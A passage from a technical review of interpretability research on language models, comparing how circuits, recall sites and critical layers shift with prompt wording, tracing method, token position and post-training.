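| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
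| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

These results support a prompt effect, but a weaker one than the 43 pairs suggest. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. Only seven pairs failed in both directions, and Rai and colleagues consider these pairs their strongest evidence of different mechanisms.

Many of the variants also change more than the wording. In entity binding, which supplies three quarters of the pairs, the model must say which object is in a given box. Eight of the task's variants differ only in which list item the question is about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This large prompt effect reflects the position of the relevant information rather than the form of the request. Other variants add a third person to a sentence or replace names with letters.

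The noise estimate comes from resampling test prompts, so it measures how much a circuit's score fluctuates, but not how much the circuit would change if the researchers traced it again from new examples of the same variant. Some small failures might have occurred even between two circuits traced for the same variant.

Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

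A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed equal numbers of addition and entity binding prompts and traced a single circuit in Llama. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits traced for the separate tasks scored only −0.17 and 0.12 when each was tested on the other task. Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity binding circuit. Averaging over several templates could likewise produce a circuit that appears to serve them all but combines different paths.

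### Different circuits for the same copying task

The main challenge to these findings is *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that tracing methods can return different circuits even when the model computes its answer in the same way. The study varied how common the tokens were but didn't compare templates.

Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target token, ten distractors and then the same five tokens again. The model had to continue with the target. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the Pile, or from all four bands combined. The researchers ran ACDC on separate datasets to trace three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 circuits in all.

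| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. But most of the variation occurs within a band. Two circuits for the same band in Pythia-1.4B had an overlap of only 0.385, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the models process rare and common tokens differently.

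The circuits also worked on each other's prompts, and were on average only two or three percentage points less accurate on other bands than on their own. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all models above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, because ACDC often kept alternative routes in different runs.

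Transfer was less even than these averages suggest. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on common tokens, but circuits from the two more common bands reached only 71.7% on rare tokens. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-token circuits, which contained most of the edges needed for common tokens. One-way transfer, the most frequent outcome in Rai and colleagues' experiment, is therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms.

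Another of their results is harder to interpret. They added "band-specific" edges, defined as edges that appear in only one condition, to the strict core, and the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the original band. Yet the gain on the original band equals the entire gap between the strict core and the complete circuit in all five models, while in a separate test, edges from only one condition contributed almost nothing. The experiment therefore seems to have added every edge outside the strict core, including edges found in two, three or four conditions. It is less surprising that these edges help on several bands, so the direct transfer of complete circuits is better evidence.

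Patching gives further support. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the last token with its state from a prompt in another band. At the best layer, the models with more than 70 million parameters produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and patching between bands worked as well as patching within a band.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

Whether a circuit seems to transfer to a different wording can depend on how researchers run it in isolation. Suppose a head in layer 10 sends its output to 50 later components, and the circuit contains two of those connections. Edge-level evaluation leaves those two intact and corrupts the other 48. Source-level evaluation leaves all 50 intact because the head belongs to the circuit.

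In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 0.12 under edge-level evaluation. The same circuit scored 0.85 higher under source-level evaluation. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 0.22. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend edge-level evaluation for comparing conditions, since source-level evaluation can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect. Many earlier studies of shared circuits used the more lenient source-level evaluation.

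### A control with two real mechanisms

A test that finds no difference between mechanisms is informative only if it would have detected a real difference. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of each prompt set whether the model should copy an answer from earlier in the prompt or ignore the rest of the prompt and use a mapping memorised in training. Apart from that token, prompts for the two rules could be identical.

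Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Removing attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged copying, while removing the MLPs in those layers damaged recall of the mapping. The researchers then traced circuits in these six models using the same procedure as before.

This time both comparisons showed a difference. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, little more than the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

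The control also suggests that the reply may not apply to Wu and colleagues' agreement templates. Overlap between frequency bands was at most 0.032 lower than overlap within a band. Among those templates in GPT-2 Small, overlap was substantial within each group and almost zero between groups, which looks more like the two-rule control. The comparison is rough, because one study traced a circuit for every prompt and the other averaged over many prompts. In one example from Wu and colleagues, patching a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs made the model favour singular ones on a different prompt.

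Another limitation of ACDC is that it keeps or removes an edge at all token positions together. This matters more for templates than for frequency bands. The copying prompts all had the same layout, so the same edge usually had the same role at each position. Rewording a request moves the words around, and the model might use the same edge at different positions under different templates, which the transfer test would not detect.

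Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distractors from the prompt, which was the closest they came to changing its form. In Pythia-160M, the circuit from these shorter prompts reached 80.4% accuracy on the standard prompts, compared with 92.4% for the standard circuit. The standard circuit was also more accurate on the shorter prompts, at 88.9% compared with 82.7%. This again looks like two versions of one mechanism, with the shorter-prompt circuit missing some useful edges.

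They also repeated their main tests on subject–verb agreement, the task for which Wu and colleagues found separate circuits. They kept the template fixed and varied the frequency of the nouns. Transfer between frequency bands was again high, and only Pythia-410M's circuits performed reliably better on their own band. The two studies don't contradict each other, because changing the frequency of the nouns can leave the agreement mechanism unchanged even if changing the sentence structure alters it.

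### One agreement circuit for several sentence types

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence against a strong effect of templates. The study tested Pythia-1B on prompts like "The key to the cabinet", where the noun nearest the verb is not its subject, and found that 18 MLP neurons and one attention head carry most of the information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

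Their test swaps activations between paired sentences. Let $G$ be the average log-probability of the singular verb minus that of the plural one. For a set of components $C$, they define

$$\text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{\text{singular}} - G^{\,C \leftarrow \text{plural}}}{G^{\text{singular}} - G^{\text{plural}}}$$

where the middle term comes from a singular sentence in which $C$ takes its activations from the plural version. A sufficiency of 1 means that changing these components has the same effect as changing the subject itself.

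The circuit also worked for sentences with no distracting noun, for two kinds of relative clause and for examples from Wikipedia. Its sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% under most changes to the template, but not when an adverb was inserted. So the step that carries the subject's number to the verb seems to stay in one layer of this model across several kinds of sentence.

This is compatible with the results for GPT-2 Small, because the models and methods differ. Yao and colleagues show that a small set of components is enough to change the verb under many templates, but not that every template uses the same remaining connections. Nadaf's vectors worked under most wordings of a request, which likewise suggests a common signal but doesn't establish a common path.

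### Paraphrases and the split-half baseline

Any comparison between wordings needs an estimate of how much a circuit changes when the wording stays the same. One way to get this is to split the data in half, trace a circuit from each half and measure how much the two circuits overlap. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) reports such a baseline for models that grade text. The tasks include rating the grammar of a sentence (CoLA), rating the similarity of two sentences (STS-B) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI).

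One version of each prompt had a reworded instruction. A stronger version also had renamed labels, for example "Input:" instead of "Sentence:". The percentages below give the overlap between the top 100 edges.

| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | New labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CoLA | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, STS-B | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
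| Qwen 2.5 7B, MNLI | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B, CoLA | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, STS-B | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MNLI | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

The averages are 65% for two halves of the data, 62% after rewording the instruction, and 42% after also renaming the labels. Rewording therefore changes these circuits about as much as resampling the data does. Renaming the labels changes them further, even though the task stays the same.

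The baseline may be too lenient towards paraphrases. Each half of the data contained fewer than 100 prompt pairs, whereas the researchers could use the full dataset for each paraphrase. Circuits from larger samples should agree better, and paraphrasing the same sentences avoids the variation that comes from using different ones. Without these advantages, the overlap after rewording might have fallen further below the baseline. For CoLA in Gemma, the paraphrased circuit agreed with the original much better than the circuits from the two halves agreed with each other, probably because the halves were small rather than because rewording helped.

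Feldhus and colleagues also changed the format more substantially, from a rating between 1 and 5 to a label such as "Yes" or "No". They propose that a shared part of the circuit evaluates the text and that separate parts convert the evaluation into the required answer. To test this, they copied activations of the shared part from a prompt with a five-star rating into a classification prompt that would normally get a negative answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this made the answer positive in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks. But on MNLI, it changed the answer in fewer than 5% of cases in the other four models.

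They attribute these failures to the later parts of the circuit, which may not respond to the copied signal. They acknowledge that the supposedly common part could instead represent the judgement differently in each format. The case for a common mechanism is therefore good in Qwen 2.5 7B and much weaker in the other models.

### Disagreement between attribution methods

The tracing method can affect a circuit more than the task does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) traced circuits for six tasks in five models with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a different backward calculation. On average, circuits from the two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

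Circuits for different tasks overlap heavily because EAP-IG tends to select whole MLPs, which contribute to many tasks at once. In Llama 3.2 3B, MLPs are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit. A circuit can therefore be important for a task without being specific to it. Ablating the EAP-IG circuit for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits for other tasks.

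Tracing individual neurons instead of whole MLPs made the circuits more specific but much less consistent. With EAP-IG, neurons that appeared in at least half the circuits for a task made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and whole MLPs. Li and Subramani's results for a single task could therefore support the conclusion that the model uses almost the same circuit for every prompt or that it uses an almost entirely new one each time, depending on the size of the components traced.

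Feldhus and colleagues found a similar disagreement between methods. The circuits found by their main method and a close variant had an edge overlap of about 0.42, averaged over ten tasks in two models. On a small sample of ten prompt pairs, the overlap between circuits from their main method and ACDC was only 0.02 to 0.03. Circuits for reworded instructions overlap far more than that, so comparing wordings is only meaningful if the tracing method stays the same.

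### From connections to layers

Circuit overlap measures how many connections, or edges, two circuits share, and most of these studies don't report how much the layers changed. A model has thousands of edges but only a few dozen layers, so two circuits can have very different edges and still perform an operation in the same layer. If one head in layer 15 finds the antonym for "The opposite of hot is" and another head in that layer finds it for "antonym(hot) =", the two circuits might share no edges even though both find the antonym in layer 15.

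Components change less than edges. When Feldhus and colleagues reworded the MNLI instruction for Qwen 2.5 7B, the top 200 edges overlapped by 75% and the components by 86%. With new labels, the overlaps were 52% and 62%.

They also measured overlap layer by layer. In the middle layers, circuits for rating sentence similarity overlapped about as much with circuits for classifying it as with circuits for other rating tasks. In the final layers, the rating and classification circuits for sentence similarity overlapped less than circuits for different tasks in the same format. This is consistent with a model that processes both formats similarly in its middle layers and then prepares different answers in its final layers.

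The pattern is less clear for individual heads. For CoLA in Gemma 3 12B, the three heads common to both formats are in layers 45 to 47, at the end of the model. Of the nine heads specific to ratings, seven are in layers 16 to 26, where the classification circuit has no specific heads. In this case, changing the format affected the middle of the network as well as the end. The evidence is weak, however, because two halves of the data for this model and task gave an overlap of only 35%.

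Some circuits span too many layers to show which one handles an operation. Li and Subramani's circuit for a single prompt is the top 10% of components, or about 23 of the 234 heads and MLPs in Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. More than 90% of the components in their EAP-IG circuits for this model were MLPs, and each layer has only one MLP, so a typical circuit includes MLPs from at least 20 layers. The method also affects depth, since EAP-IG selected more components from early layers than RelP did.

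The layer at which an answer becomes readable can change even when the mechanism appears to stay the same. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, the logit lens settled on the model's final prediction at 61–72% of depth for common tokens and 78–90% for rare ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap was about 0.29 of the network's depth, or roughly seven of its 24 layers. The tuned lens also showed a delay for rare tokens, yet the circuits for rare and common tokens were largely interchangeable. A lens could therefore show a large shift between two sets of prompts because one set has rarer answers. Testing both templates on the same words avoids this problem if the expected answers are also the same.

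## Factual recall at different token positions

The circuits in most of these comparisons give each connection the same role at every token position. Experiments on factual recall examine positions separately, and for one kind of fact in one model, the layers they identify at different positions can be 15 or more apart. A prompt's length and order determine which tokens are available to examine, so they can also change which layer is identified.

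### Two sites for one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing, a restoring patch in which the prompt is corrupted by adding random noise to the subject's vectors. Given "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, assigns "Paris" a probability of about 0.93. Adding noise to "Eiffel" lowers this to about 0.1. The experimenter then reruns the noisy prompt many times, each time restoring the clean vector at one layer and one position, and records how far the probability of "Paris" recovers.

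GPT-2 splits this prompt into 11 tokens, so a full map takes more than 500 runs. Restoring a vector has much effect only at the last token of "Eiffel" in about layers 10 to 20 and at the final token, "of", from about layer 30. Averaging over many facts, Meng and colleagues found the same two sites, with MLPs mattering most at the early one (the subject's last token) and attention at the late one (the final token).

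The early site probably starts above the bottom of the network because "Eiffel" spans three tokens. In the lowest layers, restoring one token leaves the other two noisy. Once attention has combined all three at the last token of "Eiffel", restoring the vector there brings back the whole name. The late site starts where information about the subject has reached "of".

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva and colleagues traced how information moves between the sites by blocking attention from one position to another. In their account, early MLPs add facts about the subject to the vector at the subject's last token. Information about the requested relation, such as "capital of", reaches the prompt's final token, where attention heads extract the matching fact from the subject's vector. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language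 Models* (2026) describes a very similar account as canonical, but cites later evidence that several mechanisms contribute and that their effects add up.

### The same sites in other model families

The early evidence came from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models from four families. The early-layer site at the subject's last token appeared in all four families, but restoring early attention had a larger effect in Qwen models than in most GPT and Llama models, where restoring MLPs had more effect than restoring attention.

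Two other tests weaken the evidence for this difference between families. In one, Choe and colleagues restored the subject's state but kept one kind of module at its noisy values. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, keeping attention noisy in the most influential layers reduced the effect by only 8%, compared with 84% for MLPs. They argue that information can bypass a blocked attention layer, and put more trust in a third test, which switches off a module in five neighbouring layers. That test supports the importance of early attention in most Qwen models, but also in Llama 3.2 3B.

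The dispute has little effect on which layer is credited, because both candidates are in early layers. The result for DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models is more relevant. DeepSeek made them by further training Qwen and Llama models, and they mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from, so this post-training seems not to have moved the early site. Choe and colleagues attribute the contrast between families to architecture, but none of MLP size, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary explained it, and the families also differ in their training data.

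The two sites also persist under a different training objective. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both in all four models it traced, with MLPs again dominant at the subject and attention at the answer position. Prompt language also made little difference in *Paths Not Taken* (2025), where subject and relation information reached the final token in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts.

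### Why a layer number needs a position

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measures the layer at which the request and the input word each take effect at the final token, using prompts such as "The capital of France is" and "The opposite of hot is". To track the request, the experiment copies the final token's state from "The official language of France is" into the capital prompt and checks whether the model now answers "French". To track the input word, it copies the state from "The capital of Japan is" and checks for "Tokyo". The request counts as active from the first layer where the copied state produces the expected answer more than 40% of the time, if it also does so at the next layer tested.

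A further experiment replaced the vector for "France" with the one for "Japan" at the input word. This worked in 90–100% of cases in early and middle layers but in only 2–4% in late layers. Replacing the vector at the final token showed the reverse pattern.

| Model | Request takes effect at the final token | Control of the answer passes from the input word to the final token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | layer 6 of 28 | layers 18–20 |
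| Llama 3 8B | layer 10 of 32 | layers 20–22 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | layer 16 of 36 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | layer 14 of 32 | layers 24–26 |

The request came first in every model, though its exact layer depends on the cutoff. In Llama 3 8B, raising the cutoff from 20% to 50% moves the request from layer 4 to layer 14, but the input word only from layer 18 to layer 20.

Agarwal concludes that the model has the knowledge in early layers and only moves it to the final token in later ones. The patching results don't establish this, because they show only when information moves between positions. Replacing "France" with "Japan" in the lowest layers would produce "Tokyo" even if the model didn't look up the capital until layer 25.

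Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, come closer to locating the work done at the subject. They freeze the subject's vectors after layer $\ell$, so that every higher layer sees the same state at those positions, and look for the earliest layer at which the model still answers correctly:

$$\ell_{\text{attr}}=\min\big\{\ell:\ \text{the answer is unchanged under } \text{do}(h_{k,s}:=h_{\ell,s})\ \text{for all } k>\ell\big\}$$

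where $s$ stands for the subject's positions. Over 2,000 facts per model, this layer averaged 4.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. Llama therefore needs little processing at the subject after layer 5, although in the closely related Llama 3 8B, copying the subject's state still changes the answer until about layer 20.

Even layer 5 may not be where the model retrieves the fact, because a frozen state only has to contain enough information for other positions to complete the retrieval. For 44.5% of Llama's facts, the state from that layer was not enough by itself, and retrieval failed when the layers below it carried information about a different subject.

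"The layer for recall" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could thus mean layer 5, where the subject needs no more processing, layer 10, where the request takes effect at the final token, or layer 20, where the subject's information takes over at that token. $\mathcal{L}(\theta, f, p, m)$ is therefore undefined until $p$ is specified. The position within the answer also matters. For facts several tokens long, Gupta and colleagues found that the first token needed the most layers to become the top prediction, and later tokens needed fewer. For example, when the model predicts "York" in "New York", it has already written "New".

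The layers that process a subject are also partly interchangeable. For more than 80% of facts, Hochman and colleagues found another set of layers that could process the subject when they disabled some of the usual ones. These sets ended much later, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. Training has therefore given these models more than one way to process the same subject. A change of prompt could in principle make a model switch between them, but it is unknown whether models use the later layers to process subjects when no layers are disabled.

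### Memorised strings and facts about a subject

A prompt can affect how early in the network information reaches the final token. An informal experiment traced about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL, some completed by a fact and others by the rest of a memorised string. It added noise to one token of each prompt and recorded the layer at which the effect of restoring the original activations moved from that token to the last one.

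| Type of prompt | Example, with the expected continuation in brackets | Layers where the effect passes to the last token |
|---|---|---|
| String that is not ordinary English | .co. (uk) | about 7–13 |
| Fixed English phrase | From Wikipedia, the free (encyclopedia) | about 15–22 |
| Fact about a subject | The capital city of Wales is called (Cardiff) | about 25–35 |

The transfer happens at roughly layers 10 to 15 for memorised strings and around layer 30 for facts. This is plausibly because the model can continue ".co." from the tokens themselves, but must first work out what "Wales" refers to and add facts about it. The attention patterns weakly support this, because the last token attended slightly more to the noised token in later layers when the prompt asked for a fact.

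Forty prompts in one model from 2019 are limited evidence, and needing a fact is not the only difference between the groups of prompts. The factual prompts usually had more tokens between the subject and the end, although checks on a few prompts found that this distance had little or no effect. The factual prompts were also harder for GPT-2 XL, and difficulty alone could delay the transfer. The noise was about five times as strong as in the original causal tracing work. Noise levels of 0.3 and 1 gave the same pattern as the chosen level of 0.5, but at 0.1 restoring some states lowered the probability of the right answer, which distorted the averages.

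Recalling a capital and continuing ".co." are best regarded as two operations rather than one operation in two formats, because the first maps one meaning to another and the second requires no meaning. The middle group is harder to classify, since knowing what Wikipedia is might help a model predict "encyclopedia". A fairer test of format would use prompts with the same answer, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and the film title "An American in", which both lead to "Paris". But even that pair would compare recall of a fact with recall of a title. The experiment therefore suggests that the credited layer depends on what the prompt requires, but it does not show that rewording a request for the same fact would change the layer.

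### Word order and extra tokens

Rewording a prompt can change which layer is credited with an operation without changing what any layer does. Suppose a model converts "hot" to "cold" in layer 12, at whichever of the words "hot" and "opposite" comes second, and heads in layer 20 copy the result to the end of the prompt. In "The opposite of hot is", the conversion happens at "hot", and "cold" reaches "is" in layer 20. In "Given hot, name the opposite", "opposite" comes second and is also the last token, so "cold" appears there in layer 12.

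Layer 12 performs the antonym step in both prompts, but the layer measured at the final token shifts by eight. Lengthening the second prompt, for example to "Given hot, name the opposite in one word:", would move the measured layer back to 20, because the model would again have to copy the finished answer to the end. A researcher who looked only at the final token would report a prompt effect in both cases.

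Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, show that real models use earlier positions in this way. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the year determines the team. Blocking attention from the subject to the year harmed recall most in early to middle layers. Blocking attention from the final token to the year harmed recall only from the middle layers onwards. Part of the choice between teams therefore happens at "Ronaldo", before the final token attends to the year.

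The two routes work in parallel. Each still favoured the right answer when the other was blocked, and in three of the models the two separate gains summed to within 5% of the gain with both routes open. The balance depended on the question. For political offices, 64–75% of the combined gain came through the subject, compared with 20–46% for sports teams. The balance for a given question tended to be similar across models, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.82. One of the four models, a DeepSeek model distilled from Llama, had undergone much more post-training than the Llama model in the comparison. For this kind of recall, the token position that contributes most seems to depend more on the question than on which of these models is used.

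The route through the subject exists only because the year comes first. If the prompt named Ronaldo before the year, attention could not carry the year back to "Ronaldo", and the selection would have to happen at a later token. Niwa and colleagues did not test this order because in English it requires a different construction or an unusual sentence, and any shift in layers could then come from the odd wording.

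There is little direct evidence on word order. Hochman and colleagues compared prompts like "The mother tongue of X is" with the less common reversed order, "X's mother tongue is". They found no strong trend, except that processing at the subject ended later for the reversed order in Llama but not in Qwen. They had few reversed prompts, and the two groups of prompts did not cover the same facts.

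The order in which information reaches the final token looks more stable. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Whyte and Xu, 2024) used prompts that name the subject first, such as "Given banana, the color of this fruit is". In Mistral 7B Instruct, the relation affected the final token from about layer 4, and the subject only from about layer 16. Agarwal's prompts name the relation first and gave the same sequence. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but it suggests that the relation reaches the final token before the subject, whichever the prompt names first.

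The length of the subject can also change the token positions where recall happens. When Choe and colleagues rewrote their prompts to have one-token subjects, the token just after the subject had a larger causal effect in every model they tested. They suggest that a single token gives the model too little room to build up information about the subject, so it uses the next position as well. An experiment that always patches the subject's last token would miss some of this processing for short names.

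### Addition at the last token

A model doesn't necessarily use an earlier token that is available to it. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026), Yan gave the base version of Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Calculate: 215+348 =", and the model had to give the sum as a single token. Yan then copied in states from a different addition problem, either at the last token only or at every token except the last, and checked whether the model gave that problem's sum.

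The switch was unusually sharp. Up to layer 16, copying every token except the last transferred the sum about 99% of the time, while copying only the last token never did. From layer 17 on, copying the last token always transferred the sum, and copying the others almost never did. In a second test, switching off attention in layers 17 to 32 reduced accuracy to about zero, but switching it off in layers 18 to 32 left accuracy at 99.9% or more. Yan names layer 16 as the boundary, but together, these results place the decisive transfer in the attention part of layer 17.

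The switch shows when the last token receives its input, but that input could be the finished sum or the two numbers. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, provide evidence that it is the numbers. They gave the same model sums of the form A + B + C, where it could add A and B at an early token and add C later. To prevent this, they replaced each token's state after the first 15 layers with its average over many problems with that token in the same position. This keeps each number's identity but erases the information its token's state held about the other numbers. They then let only the last token receive information from the others, and only in two layers.

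The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the questions that the intact model got right, so it did not need a partial sum at an earlier token. The two layers were 15 and 16 counting from zero, or 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering, so the studies agree closely. The result doesn't extend to every calculation, since the same restriction preserved only 31% of correct answers for A − B + C. Mamidanna and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier work on two-step factual questions, in which models resolved the first step in earlier layers and then passed the result to the final token.

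The same transfer layers also seem to work for more than one wording. Mamidanna and colleagues report that their restricted model handles problems in words, such as "The sum of 3 and 4 is", as well as problems in symbols. Yan learned directions that change a digit of the answer from the "Calculate" prompt, then tested them on three paraphrases. They worked about as well on two of them and much worse on the third.

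### Punctuation tokens

Models may also differ in which token positions store information. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer short logic questions, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then zeroed the states of either the full stops and question marks or all the other tokens at one layer.

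Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the answer in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one layer of DeepSeek and none of Gemma. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, copying the state of the first full stop from another prompt had its largest effect around layer 4, around the layer where copying the whole first sentence stopped working. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that information moves from the sentence to its full stop in these layers. If so, the layer credited with reading a fact would depend on whether the prompt ends that fact with a full stop.

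The result for question marks is less surprising. The question mark comes last in the prompt format that Chauhan and colleagues describe, so GPT-2 may simply produce its answer from that token. In the last five layers, the question mark alone was enough, as expected for a final token. The contrast with Gemma and DeepSeek could then partly reflect which token each model uses for its answer.

They also exchanged activations between layers. In GPT-2 and Gemma, the middle layers were hard to replace, whereas DeepSeek's layers were more interchangeable. Layers had more specific roles for conditional rules ("If Dave is nice then he is happy") than for general ones ("All blue things are nice"). With conditional rules, replacing the last word affected the answer only in the early layers. With general rules, the model gave the answer expected from the replacement at least 40% of the time at every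 layer, though some of this could be chance because there were only three possible answers.

Both the model and the form of the rule therefore affected the results. But the differences between models can't be attributed to training. The three models differ in size, architecture and pretraining, and Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned all of GPT-2's weights but only small added matrices in the other two.

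## Layers critical for mathematics before and after post-training

Versions of a single pretrained model allow a cleaner comparison than the three unrelated models of Chauhan and colleagues, because post-training changes the weights but not the architecture. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) used such versions in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* to test whether post-training changes which layers a model relies on for mathematics. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each as a base model and in three post-trained forms: instruction-tuned, distilled by DeepSeek from its larger reasoning model R1, and trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

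### Removing one layer at a time

Nepal and colleagues set all the attention and MLP weights to zero in one layer at a time. They then had each altered model write out answers to 1,000 problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500 and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA.

Accuracy on both mathematics sets fell most sharply at the same few layers in all four versions of a model. The last column below comes from a further test that zeroed attention and the MLP separately in the instruction-tuned versions.

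| Model | Critical layer | Relative depth | Part that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23 of 28 | 82% | attention and MLP |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 32 | 47% | attention and MLP |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 56% | almost only the MLP |

Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60–80%. With 500 to 1,000 questions per test, chance accounts for only a few percentage points of that drop. The same layers stood out at all five difficulty levels of MATH500 and in all seven of its subject areas. On TriviaQA, no layer was critical in any version. The largest drops were 10–30%, excluding the first layers, which the models need to write coherent text at all.

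### Different layers in different families

The critical layers stayed in place through post-training but are at different depths in Llama and Qwen, so something before post-training must have set them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, adds Mistral 7B Instruct, where the sharp drops occur at different layers again. Depth can differ even between one developer's models. Layer 23 was also among the most important for GSM8K in Song and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, but it is 64% of the way through that model, compared with 82% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

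Llama and Qwen differ in architecture as well as pretraining data, so the data alone may not explain which layers are critical. The models have different numbers of layers and attention heads, and they split numbers into tokens differently. Llama 3 can store a three-digit number as one token, while Qwen 2.5 uses a token for each digit. Architecture alone cannot create a critical layer, because an untrained model can't do mathematics, but it may limit where one can form during training. Separating these influences requires comparing models that differ in only one choice, such as the pretraining objective or the random seed.

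### Prompts for each version

The comparison between versions is less controlled than it first appears, because Nepal and colleagues chose prompts to suit each model. For the mathematics problems they used these formats:

| Version | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen chat markers, with an instruction to reason step by step | plain question, then "Let's think step by step" |
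| Instruction-tuned | same as base | Llama chat markers, with the role of mathematics assistant |
| Reinforcement-trained | same as base | Qwen-style chat markers |
| Distilled | description of a user talking to an assistant | same as distilled Qwen |

Three of the Qwen versions received the same prompt, so comparing them tests the effect of post-training separately from that of prompt format. In Llama, the format changed with every version, so either training or format could have caused a shift in the critical layers. The layers did not shift, and it is unlikely that the format changes cancelled out a training effect in all three post-trained versions.

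The Llama results are also weak evidence against a prompt effect. Layers 15 and 18 stayed critical under four prompt formats, but zeroing a layer affects every token position. In a solution of several hundred tokens, most positions hold the model's own working, which may look much the same whatever markers surrounded the question. For the same reason, this method could easily miss a change that post-training makes only at tokens before the answer.

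One further analysis used identical text for every version. Nepal and colleagues ran each model on a single long prompt containing 14 MATH500 problems with their solutions, and sorted the token vectors at each layer into 50 clusters. They compared each clustering $C_\ell$ with the one from the first layer, $C_0$, using normalised mutual information:

$$\text{NMI}(C_0, C_\ell) = \frac{I(C_0, C_\ell)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(C_0) + H(C_\ell)\big)}$$

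where $I$ is the information the two clusterings share and $H$ is the entropy of each. A value of 1 means that the tokens are still grouped as they were at the first layer. On the mathematics prompt, the value fell sharply at layers 20–25 in the Qwen models and 13–18 in the Llama models, and these ranges contain the critical layers. On a prompt made of trivia questions, it barely changed.

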